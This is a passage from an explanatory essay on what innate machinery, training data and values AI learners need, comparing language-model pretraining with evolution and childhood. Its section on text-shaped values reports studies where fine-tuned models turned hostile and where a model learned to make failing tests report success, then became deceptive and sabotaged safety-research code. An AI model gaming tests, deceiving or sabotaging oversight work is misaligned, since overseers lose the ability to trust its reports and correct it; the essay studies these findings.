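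The disagreement is partly about what it means for genes to "access" a concept. Byrnes's predictors give genes indirect access, since an inborn detector provides the examples from which the brain learns when to react. All these accounts need some inborn signal while the concepts form. Turner is fairly optimistic about what this means for AI, because if evolution can guide values without locating concepts directly, engineers may be able to use similar methods.

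### Whether text can supply the response

A large language model first trains on text that people wrote, much of it about what people want and how they treat each other. To predict how a story continues after one character helps another, the model has to learn something about gratitude. It can therefore learn how people respond to kindness without inheriting that response or having a programmer write it in.

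Recent experiments show that what a model learns from text affects how later training changes it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, writing it didn't suggest bad intentions, and similar training didn't have this effect.

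Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found something similar with rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test report success when the program didn't work. It also became deceptive in other situations and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When its training instructions said this kind of cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared. Children can similarly learn to bluff at cards without becoming liars, because they understand that bluffing is part of the game.

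Turing defined a reward by its effect on the events just before it. In these experiments the effect spread much further, and its direction depended on what the behaviour implied about the character of whoever was doing it. Yudkowsky thought a machine would lack this kind of conditional response. But no one designed it, and the first experiment shows how badly it can surprise developers. They can now trigger such responses through training, but they don't know everything else the training will change.

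A humanlike response isn't evidence that a language model has human motives. A child says "I'm hungry" because it is hungry, while a model can learn to produce the sentence wherever a person would probably write it. Text contains cruel characters as well as kind ones, and a model that only predicts text has to predict both well. Developers use later training to make it behave consistently like one kind of character. In Byrnes's terms, pretraining teaches a model a great deal about desires but doesn't give it the drives from which people's desires grow.

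### Values from the first lesson

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour after it has acquired most of its knowledge. In "From Model Training to Model Raising" (2026), Roland Aydin and colleagues instead propose including values from the start of training by rewriting the training text. According to Drechsler and Plump's summary, the text would present knowledge as the experience of a single first-person narrator, include social interaction, and follow a planned order.

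Results on curriculum learning give little reason to expect much from the planned order, although those experiments tested skills rather than values. The first-person narrator is a more original idea and might give a model a stable point of view, but a story about being comforted can't relieve the model's distress, because it has none.

Drechsler and Plump think that values taught only through examples would be hard to inspect. In their proposal, Formal Raising, developers write selected values as explicit rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority, and some are "hard". When the program compares two actions and only one breaks a hard rule, it rejects that one. Otherwise, it counts how many rules each action breaks at each priority level, starting with the highest, and chooses the action that breaks fewer at the first level where the counts differ.

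Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth would endanger a life, which would break a rule with priority 100. Lying would break the rule of truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program chooses the lie without needing a special exception, and it still records that the lie broke a rule. If two actions break the same rules, it reports that it can't decide, and a teacher could turn the case into a new lesson.

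The scheme's simplicity causes problems. An action either breaks a rule or doesn't, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a thousand, and the program would leave the choice between them undecided. In the demonstration, non-discrimination is a hard rule but protection of life isn't, so the program would let someone die if it could save them only by discriminating. Drechsler and Plump don't claim that their example rules are correct, and they acknowledge that the program relies on an accurate description of the situation. It can't determine for itself whether a remark is manipulative. They have written the program that compares actions, but they haven't used it to raise a model.

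Anthropic's approach relies more on explanation. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. The company says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It explains its reasons, hoping Claude will agree with them. The constitution also describes training on stories and documents about Claude in the same format as pretraining, which resembles part of Aydin and colleagues' proposal.

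Anthropic doesn't assume that this upbringing will succeed. It asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even above its broader ethical judgement, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. The constitution is good evidence of Anthropic's aims, but only tests of the model can show how far it has achieved them.

### What the experiments found

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining text of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They filtered out harmful material or rewrote it in a safer context, and added examples of refusals and a collection called Moral Education, which explains why certain requests are harmful. They also marked unsafe passages with a special tag so that the finished model could avoid producing similar text. On standard safety tests, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded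 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, and the model did no worse on general tasks. This large improvement came from all these changes together, so we can't credit the moral lessons with all of it, and refusing harmful requests is only a small part of having good values.

Cameron Tice and colleagues tested something closer to how stories shape a child's idea of who they are. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text containing different amounts of discussion about how AI systems behave, then gave them situations in which an AI system could act well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones increased it. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

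This is the clearest evidence so far that the text a model is trained on early can influence how it later behaves. It doesn't show that the models came to care about anyone, because they may have learned what people expect an AI system to do and acted accordingly. In the tests, the models also chose what to do in situations described to them, which is easier than resisting a real temptation during a long task.

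The experiments don't settle whether values have to come first. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2023) found that including human preferences throughout pretraining reduced undesirable text more than adding them afterwards, which supports Aydin and colleagues. But Korbak's team tested for things like offensive language and leaked personal information, and a model might acquire a general character on a different schedule.

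### Where the comparison with a child breaks down

Upbringing affects current language models if it means the examples, explanations and rewards they get during training. As with children, the effect depends on what the learner brings to each lesson. Pretraining gives a language model a detailed picture of how people behave, which Yudkowsky's paperclip program lacked, so the model responds to the apparent meaning of what it is taught.

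The comparison is much weaker if upbringing means being treated with affection. Developers generally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so a kind user may change the tone of one conversation but doesn't raise the model. Kindness can have a lasting effect only if developers later train on such conversations, and they decide what the model learns from them.

Children and models also differ in what keeps their values stable. On Byrnes's account, a person's desires last only as long as they predict rewards, and inborn drives supply those rewards for life. A child keeps those drives after changing schools. Without such drives, a model's values depend on what training has left in its weights, which more training can change. Drechsler and Plump cite research in which additional training unintentionally made models less safe.

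Engineers could try to give a machine lasting social drives as well as good lessons. A summary of Byrnes's revised introduction to brain-like AI lists designing reward functions and working out how human social instincts operate as research priorities. But a faithful copy of human instincts would include spite and the temptation to look away from suffering. Engineers would have to decide which instincts to leave out, and they don't yet know which ones a sense of fairness depends on.

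## What machinery a general learner needs, and whether pretraining supplies it

Engineers might have to build social drives into a general learner. Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed many other kinds of built-in machinery, such as ways of representing objects, causes and other people's intentions. Sceptics think a learner with enough experience will acquire all of these by itself. The success of language models has led to a third view, that pretraining gives a network much of what evolution gives a child.

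### Ten things to build in

In October 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun of Facebook's AI research group met in New York to debate whether AI needs more innate machinery. *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, by the organisers at NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, summarizes both positions. LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most in advanced AI. Marcus held that such systems would remain limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains.

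Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the disagreement into a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have r = 0, k = 0 and almost no a, perhaps just a rule for changing weights after a reward. Marcus points out that a and r can't really be zero, because every learner needs some basis for generalising. The two sides disagree about how much more a learner needs. At the debate, Marcus proposed ten things:

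- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables (a rule like "copy x" works for any x, including one the learner has never met)
- a distinction between types and tokens, or between cups in general and this cup
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way of representing what an object can be used for
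- continuity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, or treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears
- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits

He later thought he should have added time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. He says LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate.

Marcus's main evidence was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which seemed to support LeCun. It had learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and DeepMind described its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as starting from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that the programmers had given both programs the rules, the layout of the board, convolution and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on which ones work out well. AlphaGo Zero also had a built-in procedure based on the fact that rotating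 or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. An earlier DeepMind program had learned Atari games from the screen without rules or tree search. Marcus suspected that this program would have failed at Go, so he credited AlphaZero's success partly to its additional innate structure.

DeepMind soon showed that one of these components, the built-in rules used for planning, was unnecessary. In 2019 its program MuZero matched AlphaZero without them by learning to predict what mattered for planning. But MuZero kept tree search and convolution, so it supports Marcus on those. He also noted that AlphaZero was in some ways less flexible than a person, since it couldn't play on a board of a different size or try to lose without new training.

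LeCun's best evidence came later, from V-JEPA, which learned from ordinary video to pick out physically impossible events without any built-in representation of objects, though it succeeded mostly on an easy test. LeCun and Marcus are also closer than their debate suggests. Marcus quotes LeCun's 1989 work on convolution, which assumed that a network can't generalise well on real problems without some built-in knowledge of the task. In 2026 LeCun co-wrote the blueprint in which a search like evolution finds a learner's controller and starting state. In Marcus's terms, that learner has a large *a*. The search could also give it some *k* without an engineer having to write down what an object is.

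Elizabeth Spelke told Marcus that she thinks infants have at least six core systems but probably not many more, because a child with many systems would need extra information to work out which one to use. Marcus admits that his case for particular items on his list is weaker than his case against the blank slate, and he knew of no systematic search for innate knowledge that helps across a wide range of tasks.

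### Two hours of Frostbite

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Josh Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made a similar list in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), but started from how quickly people learn. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before freezing. After about 924 hours of experience with the game, DeepMind's Atari network scored less than a tenth as much as a human tester who had about two hours.

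Lake and his colleagues were just as interested in what a person can do after learning the game. Someone who understands Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by as little as possible. A network that has learned only which moves earn more points has to be retrained for each of these goals.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" proposes three groups of ingredients. The first is "start-up software", an early understanding of physical objects and of other people's goals. The second is learning by building models. The learner explains events by their causes, constructs new concepts from familiar parts and uses what it learned from old tasks to learn new ones faster. The third is a way to think quickly with such models, for example by falling back on habits when there is no time to plan. The paper leaves open whether children are born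 with the start-up software or learn it early, so its proposal is compatible with either side of the debate about innateness.

Later networks have met part of this challenge without the start-up software. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Weirui Ye and colleagues, describes EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero. After two hours of experience with each of 26 games, it outscored the human tester in the median game, though it remained far behind on Frostbite. Lake himself found evidence that a network can learn to combine familiar parts. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni used meta-learning to train a transformer on many small invented languages. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The network learned to interpret new combinations about as well as people did. It had no special machinery for combining symbols, but the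 researchers had designed its practice tasks to teach this skill.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against such lists is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton claims that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. In his account, this helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that made use of cheaper computation overtook those programs.

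The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, computers beat top Go players by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose building expert knowledge into a program improves it as much as ten times the computing power would. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, everyone can afford ten times as much after about five years. The knowledge therefore gives its owner a lead of about five years, and it may make the program harder to scale up.

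Sutton concludes that people should build in only methods for finding and learning things. He would leave out simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, because he thinks the world is too complicated for such ideas to capture. That would exclude much of Marcus's list and both parts of Lake's start-up software.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity was still needed but now went into designing the networks, as when people built convolution into vision networks. Sutton's own essay mentions convolution as one of the few things that modern vision systems keep.

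Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues then tested how well a vision network could work without convolution, in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks after pretraining on 1.3 million images but better after about 300 million, so with enough data it could learn what convolution would have built in.

That result supports Sutton when data are plentiful and Marcus when they are scarce. Falling computing costs don't increase the number of words a child hears or objects a child handles. An engineer with web-scale data can often leave out built-in structure, while a learner limited to a child's experience may need it. Scarcity doesn't always favour built-in structure, though, since a transformer trained on what chicks had seen recognised an object as well as the chicks did.

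### Whether language models are an example

Many people have used the bitter lesson to justify training ever larger language models. Sutton himself is doubtful, as he explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

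Patel asked why such a system couldn't start from a language model. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents it, but said that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always become locked into it. He also denied that a language model gives a learner useful prior knowledge. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so it must be checkable. In reinforcement learning, the reward shows whether an action was good, and later events show whether a prediction was right. In his view, a language model gets no feedback on whether its output was the right thing to say.

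This is a fair description of a model in use without further training, but it's less convincing about training itself. During pretraining, the next word in the text corrects every prediction, although that word shows what a person wrote, not what the model's own action would have caused. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Patel pointed out that such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions without learning how the physical world behaves.

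They also disagreed about children. Sutton sees infants waving their arms and moving their eyes without anyone to copy, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that hunting seals in the Arctic involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but considers imitation a small addition to trial and error. Imitation accounts for much of what makes humans different, though it may play only a small part in a squirrel's life. Even 14-month-olds seem to choose when to copy an adult's odd way of switching on a lamp.

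### "Crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, disagreed with Sutton in Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so animals don't learn everything from experience. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate text from the internet, and this also gives the network a lot to start with. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that is practical with present technology. He thinks the result is more like a ghost than an animal, because it imitates people without having developed as they did.

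Patel objected that evolution mostly gives us a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that in pretraining a model picks up facts but also develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. He suspects that the facts hinder models, which rely on them when they should be thinking. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

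The evidence on infants and animals suggests that evolution does both things as well. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns, and chicks expect hidden objects to stay where they went. The two processes differ more clearly in what they pass on and how they get it:

| | Evolution | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What it passes on | Genes that direct the growth of a brain | The finished weights, copied exactly |
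| How much | At most 6 × 10⁹ bits in humans | About 1.1 × 10¹² bits in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 |
| Source | Which animals survived and reproduced | About 15 trillion tokens, mostly written by people |
| Feedback | One outcome per life | A correction for every token |
| Knowledge | A little, for urgent needs | A great deal, about almost everything |
| Ability to learn | Learning rules, drives and critical periods | Learning from examples in a prompt |

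The figure for Llama 3, a model from Meta, assumes 16 bits per parameter and is almost 190 times the capacity of the human genome. (Patel's own figure for the genome, three gigabytes, is larger because it assumes a byte instead of two bits for each chemical letter.)

But the weights correspond to a grown brain, and the closest thing to a genome is the program that creates and trains the network. Karpathy's published program nanochat covers every stage of building a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines. At 40 characters per line and eight bits per character, that is around 2.6 million bits, less than a two-thousandth of the genome's capacity. The real total is larger because the program relies on other people's software libraries, but the comparison still suggests that language models begin with a very short recipe and get nearly everything else from their data.

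### A lifetime, an inheritance or both

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did compared with other animals. In his account, the members of each generation of a species together take many billions of learning steps during their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection only slightly changes how common each trait is in the next generation. A network in training, by contrast, keeps what it has learned and builds on it.

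In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope argued that if two situations look alike but have completely different causes, the outcome of one is no guide to the other. This is a good reason not to predict AI's future from human evolution, but it doesn't show that pretraining can't play the same part as evolution in preparing a learner.

Pope's premise also needs a qualification, because some learning survives the learner's death. Many animals learn from their parents, and people pass on tools, stories and books. A language model trains mainly on the written part of what people pass on. Pretraining therefore gives it information that genes never carried, and in that respect differs from both evolution and an ordinary childhood.

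Which comparison works better depends on what we count as the learner. If it is the network, pretraining is like a very long life, and the researchers who try out designs take the place of evolution. If it is a copy of the network in a single conversation, pretraining happened before its "birth", and it learns only from what it reads in that conversation. Unlike a child, a machine could also start as a copy of a trained predecessor. Sutton thinks this would be a huge saving, more valuable than learning from people.

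### What a fifteen-year-old has

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks pretraining takes the place of both childhood and evolution but isn't a good match for either. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the same kinds of mistake. He compares current models to a student who does well at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice. We would expect a better career from a student who also does well but practised for only 100 hours.

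People may learn efficiently because evolution has given them useful information in advance. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He doubts that it explains why people are good at learning language, mathematics and programming, because these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning than AI systems do.

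The argument is strongest for programming. Language is much older than programming, and it may have evolved to suit brains that already existed. Mathematics may draw on older systems for number and space, as a nativist would expect. Even programming could reuse an evolved ability to plan a series of actions. So the argument counts against an inherited module for programming, but it doesn't rule out specialised parts in the learning method. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

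He suspects that one thing people inherit is a sense of how well they are doing. In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts how things will turn out from the present situation. It gives a learner feedback before the end of a task:

change in outlook = reward now + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Suppose a chess player thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, then loses a piece and puts her chances at 20%. There is no reward yet, so the change is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and she can learn at once that the last few moves were bad. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way and came close to the best human players.

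Many reasoning models instead learn from a score for the finished solution. Training strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. Karpathy compares this to sucking supervision through a straw. Turing had noticed the same limit in teaching by reward and punishment.

Sutskever suggested to Patel that the human value function may be partly inborn, and gave the example of a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. The story resembles that of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Elliot's tumour had damaged his frontal lobes, which are also important for planning, so losing emotion may not have been the only cause of his poor decisions. Sutskever thinks a value function speeds up learning but doesn't make anything newly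 possible.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

These arguments would matter less if current systems could already learn new things as people do. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests part of this ability. Its small games come without instructions, so a player has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs, so solving a game by trying everything doesn't earn full marks, and a score of 50% doesn't mean the system solved half the games.

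The test is also relevant to Marcus's list. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, based it on Spelke's core knowledge. Solving the puzzles requires some understanding of objects, goals, number and simple geometry, but no language or facts about the world.

The best system in the foundation's original tests, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. According to the foundation's later reports, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness in September. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember. The standard harness is the same for every developer, so scores on it are the fairest to compare. As far as is publicly known, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI built representations of objects or agents into these models. If they didn't, the models must have acquired something that serves the same purpose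 well enough for many of the games.

There are two main reasons for caution. Developers knew about the test from March and could train their models on similar games, so some of the improvement may be preparation for this kind of puzzle, though people who take the test have usually played games before too. The result also depends heavily on memory. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The network was the same, so it seems that what it lacked on the standard harness was largely a good way to keep track of what it had found out. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming the model had reached artificial general intelligence.

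### Learning that lasts

When GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of a game, that knowledge is in its context, the text and images it can currently take into account, and its weights don't change. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. They mean lasting learning, since a model can use new information within a session.

A model can learn very efficiently from material in its prompt. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences. Its translations from English were about as good as those of a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. The models they tested were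 therefore better at using examples than at applying stated rules.

Patel used a calculation to explain why learning in context seems so much more intelligent than pretraining. Llama 3's 1.1 trillion bits of weights, divided by 15 trillion training tokens, come to about 0.07 bits per token. In a conversation, the same model stores 320 kilobytes for each token it processes, about 35 million times as much. However, these figures measure storage space rather than information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes only 17 bits. Most of the 320 kilobytes must therefore come from what the model had already learned about the token and its context. The comparison still supports Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy memory of the training text and the context as working memory.

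People can turn recent experience into lasting memory. Karpathy thinks this happens during sleep, when the brain moves some of the day's experience into its long-term connections. He would like models to review what happened, create practice material from it and update a small set of weights for each user. At present a system can save notes and read them later, which works for a client's address but less well for a skill that is hard to put into words. Sutton considers lasting learning essential, because nobody can teach a machine in advance about every workplace and person it will meet.

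New training can damage what a network already knows, and protecting that knowledge can hinder new learning, as it did in the experiments with second languages. Sutton sees such damage as a sign that networks generalise badly. When they do generalise well, he gives much of the credit to researchers who adjusted them until they worked.

It is also uncertain how much practice people need to learn a new skill. Sutskever says a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours, but learners who pass the British driving test have typically had about 45 hours of lessons, plus private practice. They have also spent years watching roads and moving through the world. A fair comparison between people and models would count this preparation as well as the model's pretraining. Even so, the teenager can still drive the next day, while a model that has learned a game in its context has to keep its notes or learn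 the game again.

### The candidates compared

The entries in the last column of the table describe large language models and agents based on them. "Built in" means engineers supply the component before or during training, "learned" means it develops from the data, and "missing" means the deployed system can't use the component on its own.

| Machinery | Who considers it necessary | Evidence for | Evidence against | Current systems |
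|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and agent representations | Marcus and Spelke; Lake and colleagues want them early, innate or not | Separate codes for objects helped PLATO learn physics; chicks expect permanence despite contrary experience | Networks without them learned to outline objects from children's video; high scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Learned, but unreliable for hidden objects in realistic video |
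| Predictive objective | Dupoux and colleagues; Sutton, if the learner predicts the results of its own actions | Pretraining; learning motion and depth from children's video | DeepMind's first Atari program learned many games from reward without predicting the screen | Built in for training |
| Memory replay | Karpathy, as a counterpart to sleep; Dupoux and colleagues | Networks learned one home's speech only with many repetitions | A video network learned in order with far fewer repetitions | Built in when engineers repeat data; missing after deployment |
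| Exploration drive | Oudeyer and colleagues; Sutton wants a reward for understanding | Curiosity roughly halved the training a robot needed | Robots without it nearly caught up; language models learn from text that others chose | Mostly missing as a lasting drive; models can explore when a task requires it |
| Social learning | Patel, following Henrich, for human culture | People can't work out complex skills alone; infants learn better about things they have pointed at | AlphaZero surpassed people without copying their games | Learned from text; choosing whom to trust or ask is mostly missing |
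| Learning schedule | Elman; Dupoux and colleagues describe a child's blurred sight and limited movement as a possible curriculum | Early blur can do lasting harm to a network; easy material first helps when training is short | Random order usually works as well in long training | Built in as stages of training; a gradual loss of flexibility is usually missing |
| Value signals | Sutton; Sutskever, at least for efficiency; Byrnes, for social motives | TD-Gammon; poor decisions after damage to emotional processing | Reasoning models improved with scores only for finished answers | Built in as rewards during training; lasting drives are missing |
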